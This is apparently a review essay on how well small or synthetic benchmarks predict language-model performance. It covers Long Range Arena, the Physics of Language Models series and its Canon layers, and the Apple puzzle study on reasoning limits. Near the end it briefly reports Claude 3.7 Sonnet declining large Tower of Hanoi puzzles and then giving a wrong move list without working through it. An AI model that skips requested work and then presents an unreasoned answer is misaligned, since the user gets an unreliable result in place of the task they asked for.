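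The scores that started the debate were correct for networks trained under the benchmark's rules. The claim about rankings failed mainly because people applied it to pretrained networks, which the benchmark had excluded.

The text task was also a weak test of whether a network can use distant information. Miralles-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network in which each internal feature could draw on only 8 bytes on either side. It scored 89.0 per cent, while MEGA scored 90.4. A network can therefore do very well on this task by combining evidence from short fragments, even though the reviews are long. A network may also attend to distant tokens without needing them, so Tay and colleagues' measurements of how far a trained transformer's attention reached do not establish their conclusion that the tasks needed distant information. Pathfinder is a better test, because a convolutional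 network that could reach 90 pixels in each direction, or about three rows of the picture, did no better than guessing.

### Where differences remained or grew

Self-pretraining did not remove every difference. Amos and colleagues also tested networks on raw audio of spoken words. When the networks could use the whole recording, pretraining reduced S4's lead from 9.2 points to 5.0. When they could use only earlier parts of the recording, as a language model does with text, the lead stayed at about 9 points. On medical signals, pretraining slightly worsened most predictions, so the title's "never" is too strong.

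S4 also has a practical advantage on very long inputs. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, pretraining raised S4's score from 68 to 87 per cent, but the transformer needed too much compute to run. The tie on shorter inputs therefore doesn't help a developer who lacks the compute to run the transformer on long ones.

Pretraining on the inputs of a single task, sometimes only tens of thousands of them, is still very different from pretraining a large language model. Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2022) came closer to ordinary practice in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*. They tuned eight efficient kinds of attention on the benchmark's three text-based tasks, and each averaged between 59.3 and 61.7 per cent. They then pretrained a large model with each kind on a collection of mostly long documents and tested it on practical tasks such as answering questions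 about documents.

| Kind of attention | Long Range Arena, text-based tasks (%) | Perplexity on hidden words after pretraining | Exact answers to questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyström | 61.7 | 3.79 | 51.5 |
| Blockwise local window | 61.4 | 3.39 | 68.1 |
| Performer | 61.0 | 5.58 | 24.5 |
| Linformer | 59.3 | 4.14 | 59.8 |

Nyström tied for first place on the benchmark but answered far fewer questions correctly than the local window model, in which tokens attend only to their own block of text and parts of the neighbouring ones. Performer ranked in the middle on the benchmark but last on the questions. So pretraining does not make all architectures equal. Xiong and colleagues changed the tasks and the size of the models as well as the pretraining, so their results do not show how much each change mattered. But they directly tested whether the benchmark predicts performance in practical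 use, and for these designs it mostly did not.

### The case for training from scratch

It is still reasonable to measure how well models perform when trained from random weights. Researchers who study architectures want to know what a design contributes by itself, and pretraining on a large text corpus can hide this. A design that learns from few examples may also be valuable where data are scarce, such as when a laboratory has only a few hundred labelled recordings from a new sensor.

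This defence supports only the narrower claim that S4 learned these tasks from fewer examples than a transformer needed, not the claim that S4 is better at using long inputs. Even the laboratory should probably pretrain its network on its own recordings, since this can help without extra computing. Amos and colleagues found that pretraining helped S4 most when they cut the training set to a small fraction, so having little data is a poor reason to skip it. Miralles-González and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring how efficiently a model learns from data separately from how well it handles distant information.

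### Long-input tests in 2025 and 2026

*Never Train from Scratch* won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2024, and Amos and colleagues restated its conclusions in 2025, but researchers still use Long Range Arena under its original rules. *LUNA* (2025) describes the benchmark as widely used and follows its official settings. *W4S4* (2025) repeats that S4 matched or exceeded transformers on it. *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) uses it more modestly, to compare an efficient transformer with and without a single modification, though the improvement might still disappear after pretraining.

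Mamba gives another reason to doubt that Long Range Arena predicts success with language. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, note that Mamba models language well but consistently does badly on the benchmark, even though it descends from S4. What Mamba retains from a sequence depends on the content. This suits language, where a few words carry much of the meaning, but there is little reason to retain pixels of one shade better than others. Yu and Erichson's modified version improved greatly on the benchmark, overtaking S4, but its perplexity on language stayed about the same as Mamba's.

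Other researchers test long-input ability after pretraining. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) describes two main kinds of test: real tasks, such as understanding long documents, and synthetic tasks, such as finding a fact hidden in a long text. RULER is a widely used collection of synthetic tests. A pretrained model can still fail for reasons that can be fixed without further training. In *LongMamba* (2025), the perplexity of pretrained Mamba models rose above 40 on inputs of more than 10,000 tokens, but a training-free modification kept it below 20.

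Transformer developers usually add a stage called context extension, in which they adjust how the model encodes position and continue training it on longer texts. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) tested whether results from before this stage predict results after it. They pretrained 26 transformers with 7 to 8 billion weights on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended each with another 10 billion. The models differed only in details, such as whether some layers attended only to nearby tokens.

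Before extension, the models scored very similarly on 16 standard benchmarks. Afterwards, their scores on HELMET, a set of long-input tests, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The standard benchmarks accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation in HELMET scores, and a shorter version of HELMET run before extension accounted for 32 per cent. The differences persisted with more extension. After 50 billion extra tokens, the worst design still scored lower than Meta's Llama 3 design had after 1 billion.

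Pretraining narrowed the gap between transformers and S4, whereas context extension revealed differences that earlier tests had largely missed. Researchers therefore can't assume that a missing stage of training would favour one kind of design or make all designs more alike. They have to include the stage, though not necessarily at full scale. When Bertsch and colleagues extended the context of two of their designs at several points in pretraining, the difference between the two was consistent, especially from 140 billion tokens onwards. Developers usually pretrain for far longer than that, so they could run this comparison before committing to a design.

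## The Physics of Language Models experiments, from synthetic problems to 8-billion-parameter models

Most of the ranking that Long Range Arena produced disappeared once the models were pretrained. Researchers who rank architectures with small synthetic tasks therefore need to check their results on pretrained language models. *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers led by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, includes one of the largest checks of this kind. In Part 2.1 (2024), he and three colleagues trained a small network only on artificial problems and used it to draw broad conclusions about how language models reason. A reviewer called the study ill-designed. In Part 4.1 (2025), Allen-Zhu used other artificial tasks to compare architectures and develop a new component. Part 4.2, dated December 2025, tests those comparisons on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

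### Word problems modulo 23

Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu wanted to know whether language models learn to reason about school mathematics or only memorise templates. Testing a model pretrained on internet text cannot settle this, because nobody knows which problems were in its training data. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, too few to train a network from random weights. The researchers therefore wrote a program, iGSM, that generates any number of problems with full solutions.

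One of their easy examples is about backpacks in schools. It consists of sentences such as "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17", in random order, and ends with "How many Backpack does Central High have?" The solution runs as follows:

- Central High has 17 + 13 = 7 film studios.
- Each film studio has 12 + 13 + 7 = 9 school daypacks.
- Each film studio also has 13 messenger backpacks, which makes 9 + 13 = 22 backpacks.
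- Central High therefore has 7 × 22 = 16 backpacks.

The arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and 30 becomes 7. This keeps the numbers small, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from bad logic than from a mistake in long multiplication. The problem also describes another school's studios, which the solution does not use.

The researchers trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on problems that take up to 15 operations to solve. It solved 99 per cent of new problems like these and most problems with 20 to 23 operations. The test problems had solution structures that were not in the training set, so the network could not have memorised them. It also almost never calculated a quantity the question did not require.

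Ye and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the network's internal numbers. Before the network had written anything, the classifiers identified with high accuracy which quantities the solution would need, and the researchers concluded that the network plans ahead. In a harder version of the test, the classifier labelled 93 to 96 per cent of all quantities correctly, but it wrongly labelled as necessary more than half of those that the network calculated unnecessarily. This correlation is some evidence that the internal information affects what the network writes, but the researchers did not alter that information to see whether the solutions changed.

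The classifiers could also detect which quantities depended on which others, even when the question did not require this. Ye and colleagues called this a possible "preliminary signal of where the G in AGI can come from" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In another experiment, a network with 16 narrow layers solved harder problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many weights. OpenAI's scaling law predicts average loss, not particular skills, so this result does not refute it, although their slide for *Physics of Language Models* at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, presents it as doing so. In the paper, they are more careful and "refrain from overstating" how directly their findings apply to models like GPT-4.

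### Davis's review

Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, argued that iGSM problems are nonsense and have almost nothing in common with real word problems. He contrasted them with a GSM8K problem about a Mrs Lim, who milks her cows and sells some of the milk. Solving it requires knowing that a sale leaves her with less milk and more money, and that "twice a day" does not call for multiplying by two. In iGSM, every sentence states that one quantity equals some combination of others.

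Ye and colleagues called their dataset highly diverse because problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates. Davis replied that this amounts to only about four choices per operation, whereas English has more than 10⁵⁰ meaningful sentences of 15 words. (He gives 3.9 choices, but the 15th root of 7 billion is about 4.5.) The dataset is extremely uniform as language, but 7 billion templates are more than enough to rule out memorisation, which is why the researchers counted them.

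Davis also objected to the arithmetic. Because iGSM uses modular arithmetic, 7 children with 20 cookies each have 2 cookies altogether. Modular arithmetic also has no sensible way to rank numbers by size, so the problems cannot include questions about who has more. Davis suggested first giving every quantity a plausible small value and then writing sentences that fit those values. This would have kept the numbers small without changing the rules of arithmetic.

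Davis's most general objection was that the researchers had trained "a transformer, not a large language model". A large language model learns from a huge and varied body of text, while this network had seen a few hundred words in about half a dozen sentence patterns. Davis thought the training data mattered at least as much as the architecture, so results from one kind of network would reveal little about the other. He accepted that if the small network can do something, "that means that an LLM might be able to do it", but he rejected the broader claims.

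He anticipated the defence that the setting was a deliberate idealisation, in the tradition of physics. He replied that the study should then have used bare equations modulo 23, since language and knowledge of the world are what make word problems interesting. He would not have written his long critique if the title had described the study as one of arithmetic constraints modulo 23. His reply is a good answer to claims about word problems, but it is weaker against the narrower finding that a transformer can learn to put a long series of dependent calculations in a workable order, because that finding does not depend on the sentences making sense.

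Ye and colleagues published *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1, at ICLR several months after the review. The slide repeats the broad claims about language models. Part 4.2 does not cite Davis, but one task in Part 4.1 consists of bare equations modulo 23, much as he had recommended.

### A re-run of the word-problem experiments

Davis did not criticize the finding that the network writes the shortest possible solution. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) examined what that finding means. They trained networks of the same size on the same kind of problem. These networks were 98.8 per cent accurate at 15 operations, 83 per cent at 20 and 58 per cent at 23, whereas the original network's accuracy had stayed at about 80 per cent or higher. Ye and colleagues' result for longer problems is therefore less dependable than it seemed. The steep decline also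 suggests that length is a real difficulty, although Davis had dismissed the result as unimpressive because the test problems differed only in length.

Because the program records every dependency in a problem, the researchers could check each step of a solution as well as the answer. At 15 operations, 0.5 per cent of correct answers came with an invalid solution. At 23 operations, 31.6 per cent did, and just over half of these invalid solutions were well formed and had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. A correct answer was therefore much weaker evidence of a valid solution on problems longer than those in training.

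To test the planning claim, Puduppully and colleagues first trained a network on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40 per cent of its solutions were as short as possible, compared with 99.9 per cent after ordinary training. This shows that the network imitates the style of its training examples. The network given ordinary training could still have been planning, because it had to work out which quantities mattered in each new problem.

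Another experiment tested planning more directly. In every training problem, the question asked for the quantity at the end of a chain of calculations, which no other quantity depended on. A network that always worked towards the end of the chain would therefore appear to be selecting the steps the question required. When the researchers changed only the question, so that it asked for a random quantity, the share of correct solutions that contained an unnecessary step rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the unnecessary steps led towards the quantity the original question had asked for.

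Over 90 per cent of the correct solutions in this test still had no unnecessary step, so Puduppully and colleagues go too far in concluding that the network's ability to give the shortest solution "fails". A network that simply headed for the end of the chain would have added unnecessary steps in most cases. The results fit better with a network that usually selects only the necessary steps and has a small bias left over from training. Ye and colleagues had got a similar result in a similar test, with an average of 0.12 unnecessary quantities per solution at 20 operations, compared with 0.18 in the re-run. The planning result therefore holds up fairly well for this small network, although neither experiment shows that a model trained on ordinary text plans in the same way.

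### Five tasks for comparing architectures

*Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, examines which architectures learn a given skill fastest, a question better suited to artificial tasks. University researchers often compare architectures by pretraining 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu found that changing only the random seed could move a model's score by 4 percentage points on one standard benchmark and 9 on another, while the differences between architectures are often about 2 points.

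He also distrusts perplexity, because a model can lower it by memorising common patterns without getting better at reasoning. Many reasoning tests can't separate good architectures from bad ones at this scale either, because all his models did no better than guessing on even the simplest two-step questions. Ordinary text contains few clear examples of two-step reasoning, and a network may learn it suddenly after a long delay that depends partly on chance.

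To solve this, he trained networks with fewer than 100 million weights (more for the knowledge task) on data with plenty of examples at every level of difficulty. He devised five tasks, some adapted from earlier parts of the series.

| Task | Skill | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything that an item depends on, in a workable order |
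| Capo | Storing knowledge | Remember facts from invented biographies |
| Mano | Using stored knowledge | Work out nested sums modulo 23, e.g. (5 × 8) + (3 − 9) = 11 |
| Lano | Language structure | Produce sequences that obey an artificial grammar |

A small Depo item might contain the pairs

B E, C A, A D, E C, D B,

where the second letter in each pair is the successor of the first. Asked for the third successor of A, the network has to go from A to D, from D to B and from B to E, and answer "E". It has to do this in a single pass, without writing down D or B. In the real task there are up to 375 items in a cycle and up to 8 steps, or up to 125 items with longer names and up to 16 steps.

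Each step in Depo is an associative recall, but Allen-Zhu left out the simple recall and copying tasks that are central to Mechanistic Architecture Design because small, shallow networks can already do them. He also chose not to test networks on inputs longer than those in training. He trained every architecture for the same number of steps and kept the best result from several learning rates. He therefore reads the scores as differences in the "speed of skill acquisition, not absolute capability". This restriction is sensible because several apparent failures on recall tasks disappeared when other researchers tuned or trained the networks differently.

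### Canon layers

The experiments led Allen-Zhu to a component that he calls a Canon layer, after the musical form in which a melody repeats at fixed delays. A transformer can move information between tokens only through attention, even if the information has to travel only one place. A Canon layer gives it a direct route. If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t at some point in the network, the layer replaces it with

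h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃,

where w₀ to w₃ are lists of trainable weights and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Suppose one entry is 3 for the current token and 1, 0 and 2 for the three tokens before it, starting with the nearest. With weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25, the new entry is 3 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 4.3. Allen-Zhu adds the operation at up to four points in each block of the network. In a transformer with 8 billion weights, this adds 0.07 per cent more.

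Canon layers greatly improved performance on the small tasks. After training on Depo problems with up to 8 steps, an ordinary transformer got almost no 4-step problems right, while one with Canon layers got more than half of the 8-step problems right. Allen-Zhu estimates that Canon layers increase reasoning depth two- to fourfold overall. They also improved gated linear attention (GLA), a simple kind of recurrent network, so much that it matched more elaborate designs.

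Recall normally takes two attention layers, and a Canon layer can replace the first, but saving one layer cannot explain such a large gain in a network with 8 or 12 layers. Allen-Zhu proposes that a network learns one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on, and that Canon layers help it correct what it computes at earlier tokens as it learns the harder questions. He reports that putting Canon layers only in the first block gave a small part of the benefit. He also reports that in some cases Canon layers did not change how fast a network learned one-step questions but helped a lot with deeper ones. These results are evidence against the saved-layer explanation, but they do not directly confirm his.

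Other architectures already mixed nearby tokens. Mamba does it with a short convolution, and Primer, an earlier transformer, has one in its attention. Allen-Zhu's contribution was to separate this component from the rest of the architecture, find better places for it and measure its effect on different skills. A later success for Canon layers is therefore only moderately surprising, and it is weaker evidence that the five tasks have predictive power than the success of an entirely new idea would be.

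### Sixty-four larger models

When Allen-Zhu first added Canon layers to transformers with 1.3 billion weights and pretrained them on 100 billion tokens, he saw no clear gain. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, reports 64 much longer training runs on models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights. He trained each model on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen runs compare ordinary transformers, built like Meta's Llama models, with versions that have Canon layers. The other 48 compare three kinds of recurrent network, which he calls linear models because the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text. Each 8-billion-weight run costs about $100,000.

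The table gives results for models with 8 billion parameters. The first column of scores averages 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The passage questions are about a text in the prompt.

| Model | 13 benchmarks (%) | MMLU (%) | Passage questions (%) | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
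| Transformer | 66.9 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 9.60 |
| Transformer + Canon | 67.7 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 9.19 |
| Mamba2 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 9.36 |
| Mamba2 + Canon | 67.2 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 9.32 |
| GLA5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 9.47 |
| GLA5 + Canon | 68.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 9.22 |
| GDN2 | 68.0 | 63.1 | 61.3 | 9.38 |
| GDN2 + Canon | 68.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 9.20 |

Canon layers raised the transformers' benchmark average by 0.8 to 1.5 points, depending on model size and training length. The gains were small but consistent. Allen-Zhu trained each pair of models at two learning rates, and the version with Canon layers scored higher in all eight comparisons. In every setting, even the worse run with Canon layers scored higher than the better run without them.

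He also measures the gain by how many tokens the improved model needs to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score. At 8 billion weights it needed about 723 billion out of 1 trillion, or 27.7 per cent fewer, which he rounds to 30 per cent. The reduction was 32 per cent at 3 billion weights and 25 per cent at 1.3 billion. Each training step takes 2 to 3 per cent longer with Canon layers in his optimised code, so training time falls by almost as much as the number of tokens.

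Claims like this often depend on a poorly tuned baseline. Allen-Zhu cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which savings of 29 to 50 per cent from new training algorithms shrank to at most 9 per cent once the standard method was well tuned. His own baseline looks sound, since it scored 2.5 points higher than a similar transformer that Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. It is less clear how much the Canon layers contributed, because his transformers with Canon layers also used rotary embeddings on only a quarter of the usual dimensions. None of the large runs tests the two changes separately, so the 28 per cent is their combined effect.

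Allen-Zhu also points out that his best transformer matched Llama 3.1 8B with about a fifteenth of the training tokens. On the ten benchmarks he used for this comparison, his ordinary transformer scored 62.6, his transformer with Canon layers 63.6 and Llama 63.2. Canon layers added only one point, so most of the efficiency must have come from other parts of his set-up, probably mainly the training data.

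### The tie between GLA5 and GDN2

GLA5 and GDN2 are Allen-Zhu's improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Both keep a grid of numbers S as their state. For each token they compute a key k and a value v, and update the state as follows:

GLA: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

GDN: Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here α makes old information fade, and β, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the network writes. GLA adds the new value to what the state already holds. GDN follows the delta rule, so it adds only a fraction β of the difference between the new value and the stored one. If the state holds 6 for some key, the new value is 10, nothing fades and β is 0.5, a later look-up gives 16 in GLA and 8 in GDN.

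Without Canon layers, GDN2 had the higher benchmark average at every size, by up to 1.1 points. With Canon layers, the two models were never more than 0.3 points apart, and their training losses were almost the same. Experiments with small networks had produced the same tie. Allen-Zhu suggests that the delta rule may do little more than make nearby tokens easier to use, which Canon layers do more simply.

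The results do not fully support that conclusion. Even with Canon layers, GDN2 kept a lead on MMLU of 1.3 points at 3 billion weights and 1 point at 8 billion. The delta rule is also meant for replacing old information, while most of the 13 benchmarks depend on facts learned in training. Equal scores on them are therefore weak evidence that the delta rule is useless for a task like tracking a variable whose value changes.

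### Retrieval from short texts

On the 13 benchmarks, linear models looked at least as good as transformers. Allen-Zhu then gave all the models a simple retrieval test. The prompt contained the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated text from Wikipedia, and the model had to give the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would give 20 per cent accuracy.

Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99 per cent. With 500 tokens of it, transformers still scored at least 99.5 per cent, while linear models scored between 72 and 98 per cent. The linear models with 8 billion weights scored between 95 and 98 per cent, so the abstract's claim that linear models cannot reliably retrieve from 500 tokens sounds worse than the result. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model of that size scored 68 per cent, while both transformers scored more than 97 per cent. The whole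 prompt was still well within the length the models had seen in training.

Lack of memory probably doesn't explain the linear models' weakness. Each block of an 8-billion-weight linear model has a state of about a million numbers, far more than it needs to store five names and years. But because the question comes last, the model has to learn to keep the years while it processes irrelevant text, whereas a transformer keeps every token anyway. Allen-Zhu therefore describes the weakness as slow learning, and acknowledges that longer training or better data might remove it.

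The linear models' weak recall did not show up in their perplexity either. At 8 billion parameters, every linear model had lower perplexity on WikiText than the ordinary transformer. In *Zoology*, by contrast, poor recall accounted for most of the perplexity gap between gated convolutions and transformers. A model with weak recall can therefore still have good average perplexity if it is strong enough at predicting other text.

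Some existing tests did show the difference, including the passage questions in the table, on which the ordinary transformer beat every linear model. A popular test that hides an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text did not show it, because all the models scored above 99 per cent at 500 tokens. Such a sentence stands out more than a birth year, which looks like the text around it. Benchmarks that mostly measure stored knowledge therefore miss the linear models' deficit, as do retrieval tests that are too easy. Anyone choosing a model to answer questions about documents would need a test that resembles that use.

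Allen-Zhu's small linear models had also retrieved poorly, so this prediction held. However, the birth-year test had already shown a less clear difference between the architectures in his models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. A well-chosen question could therefore reveal the weakness in a modest language model without any synthetic training.

### Questions that need two steps

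Another test gives three people's birth years and then pairs each person with a new person born in the same year. The model has to give one new person's birth year without first writing the name of the original person in the pair. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3 per cent accuracy.

Almost every model stayed within 5 points of that figure, even with no unrelated text. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, with and without Canon layers, did better, scoring about 50 per cent. Over 1,000 questions, this is clearly better than guessing, but a model that could only rule out one of the three years would score the same. Most of the advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of other text. He also tried different wordings, worked examples and hybrid models that combine attention with linear layers, but none of these produced reliable answers.

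Experiments on small networks suggested that transformers learn multi-step look-ups faster than linear models, and that Canon layers help them go two to four times deeper. Neither prediction has been properly tested in language models, because those models barely learned two-step look-ups. Only transformers scored above chance, which is slight support for the first prediction. But the gain in reasoning depth, the largest effect of Canon layers on the artificial tasks, has not yet appeared in a model trained on ordinary text.

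Allen-Zhu had planned to use large-scale pretraining as the ground truth for checking the small tasks, but he now thinks the small tasks are closer to being the ground truth. They can reveal differences that even a $100,000 pretraining run misses, and one small run costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as a large one. He rightly argues that two models with the same near-random score may still differ in how easily they could learn the skill being tested.

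But a clear difference on a small task may be irrelevant to language models, or reverse in them. Tests in low-pressure wind tunnels also showed a clear difference between thick and thinner wing sections, but ranked them in the wrong order for maximum lift. When experiments on large models cannot yet confirm a ranking from small tasks, that ranking is a hypothesis about large models. It could be tested by adding many two-step examples to the pretraining text of models with different architectures and comparing how fast they learn. Allen-Zhu recommends including such examples early in pretraining, but the 64 runs did not compare different times for introducing them.

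### Predictions that held and predictions that failed

Part 4.2 lists seven findings from the small networks and compares them with both scales of pretraining.

| Finding in small networks | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion weights, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Yes, in every matched pair |
| With Canon layers, using rotary embeddings less helps on longer inputs | Yes | Yes, for the two changes together |
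| Canon layers help GLA most, GDN less and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Mostly |
| GLA with Canon layers matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Matches, but within the noise | Yes, on the benchmark average |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Yes, but in unpublished runs |
| Linear models retrieve poorly | Yes, less convincingly | Yes |
| Linear models learn multi-step look-ups more slowly | All models guess | No model is reliable |

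This record is good, but slightly weaker than it looks. The predicted order of gains did not hold for the benchmark average at 3 billion weights, where Canon layers added 1.2 points to Mamba2, as much as to GLA5 and more than to GDN2. Readers cannot check the prediction about the output gate, because Allen-Zhu has published neither the small experiments nor the comparisons of the new gate with the old.

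His list also leaves out a failed prediction. Part 4.1 concluded that adding Canon layers to linear models "never hurts". But at 1.3 billion weights, Mamba2 with Canon layers scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU than Mamba2 without them throughout the second half of training. Part 4.2 acknowledges this as a setback.

Allen-Zhu published the first version of Part 4.1 in May 2025 and released his large transformers that July, so the prediction about transformers was public before the models were. He added the GDN experiments in a later version, so the published dates do not show that he predicted the tie between GLA and GDN before seeing the large runs.

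It is also unclear why Canon layers helped in the later runs and not in the earlier ones. The later models were trained on at least ten times as many tokens, and the text was also of higher quality. Allen-Zhu says he cannot tell which mattered. The gain did not require a large model, since it appeared at 1.3 billion parameters. A developer with 100 billion tokens of excellent text therefore cannot tell from these results whether Canon layers would help.

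### Davis's objections after the larger runs

The new experiments answer part of Davis's general objection. The models in Part 4.2 are language models by his definition, trained on a vast range of ordinary text, and several architecture rankings from small artificial tasks held for them. Davis was too pessimistic about how much a small transformer could reveal when the architectures are this similar and the models have up to 8 billion parameters.

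His criticisms of Part 2.1 are largely unaffected. None of the 64 runs used iGSM, and the benchmarks did not include a word-problem set like GSM8K. Allen-Zhu did not look inside the large models for signs of planning, or compare deep and shallow models of the same size. Ranking architectures successfully does not make problems about 7 children with 2 cookies a better guide to how language models understand word problems.

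### Independent evidence

Allen-Zhu is the sole author of Parts 4.1 and 4.2. He designed the artificial tasks, the Canon layers and the birth-year tests, and he ran the comparison at scale. He could have favoured his own ideas in many of these choices, even unintentionally. He has reduced this risk by publishing the code, the results and the weights of the 16 transformers. The weights of the 48 linear models are not public, so anyone who wants to examine them must retrain them.

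The retrieval result has the best outside support. Allen-Zhu cites earlier work that found similar weaknesses in copying and phone-book lookup, including in an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

Support for Canon layers is less direct. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a short convolution let a single attention layer solve a recall task, which supports the basic idea, but only in tiny networks. The developers of two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin, have since added short convolutions at or near some of the same points. This suggests that the idea is useful in practice, but adoption is not a controlled comparison. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) treats Canon layers as one of several ways to mix nearby tokens and argues for replacing them with attention over a short window. Repeating the transformer comparison at 1.3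 billion weights would take roughly 7,000 GPU-hours per run, about a sixth of the GPU-hours needed at 8 billion. Varying the rotary embeddings separately in that repeat would show how much of the saving comes from Canon layers.

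## Puzzle failures as evidence of a general limit on reasoning

The later parts of *Physics of Language Models* mostly ranked architectures. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made something closer to a claim about a limit, that reasoning models may be unable to reason in a general way. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The paper supported its claim by testing several of them on four small puzzles.

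| Puzzle | What the model has to do | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, moving each only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs in a two-seat boat |
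| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

Researchers can make these puzzles harder without changing the rules, and a program can check every move. Shojaee and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer and collected 25 answers for each puzzle size. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

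On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, every model scored close to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near that size, even though most were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

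"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports an experiment in which the prompt included a solution algorithm, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The paper presents this result as especially telling, because following a procedure should be easier than finding one. That is a fair point about Hanoi, where the algorithm generates the correct moves directly. For Checker Jumping, however, the supplied algorithm was a backtracking search, which tries every legal move and retreats from dead ends. It gives no rule for choosing the right move, so a model that followed it would still have had to find the solution largely by trial and error.

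### Marcus's reading

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" to large language models. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it, and he took the puzzle failures as new evidence for this. Claude solved fewer than 80 per cent of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight, although solutions are freely available online and first-year students write programs to solve the puzzle. Marcus concluded that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms" and not a direct route to artificial general intelligence.

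He granted that many people also fail with eight discs. But he argued that people built computers because humans are bad at long calculations, and that a general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He also warned that users who see a model succeed with four discs can wrongly conclude that it has a general solution.

Other readers went much further. *give me a reason ing model* reproduces a post, viewed 12 million times, that claimed Apple had proved reasoning models don't reason at all.

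### Long answers and small errors

Critics replied first that some of the puzzles were too long. The original study included Hanoi puzzles with 15 discs, which take 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, moves. Lawsen (2025) estimates in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. The last column of the table below is calculated separately, on the assumption that a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent.

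| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Solving the Hanoi puzzle with 15 discs required 327,670 tokens, more than any model in the study could output, so every model was certain to fail. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs.

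Some models also declined the task. A critic who reran the test found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to puzzles with nine or more discs typically began with a comment that there were too many moves to work through, followed by the correct algorithm and then a wrong list of moves, produced without reasoning about it. This is a much more ordinary explanation for the shorter reasoning on large puzzles than a fundamental limit, and reading a few of the answers would have revealed it.

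Neither reply explains the failures with eight discs. Marcus points out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the 255 moves required are well within the token limits, and Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move typically came after only about 40 moves. Accumulated small errors explain only part of the decline. If Claude solved 80 per cent of seven-disc puzzles and made errors at the same rate per move with eight, it should have solved about 64 per cent of those, because the solution is twice as long. It solved almost none, so either it made errors more often on the larger puzzle or it changed its approach.

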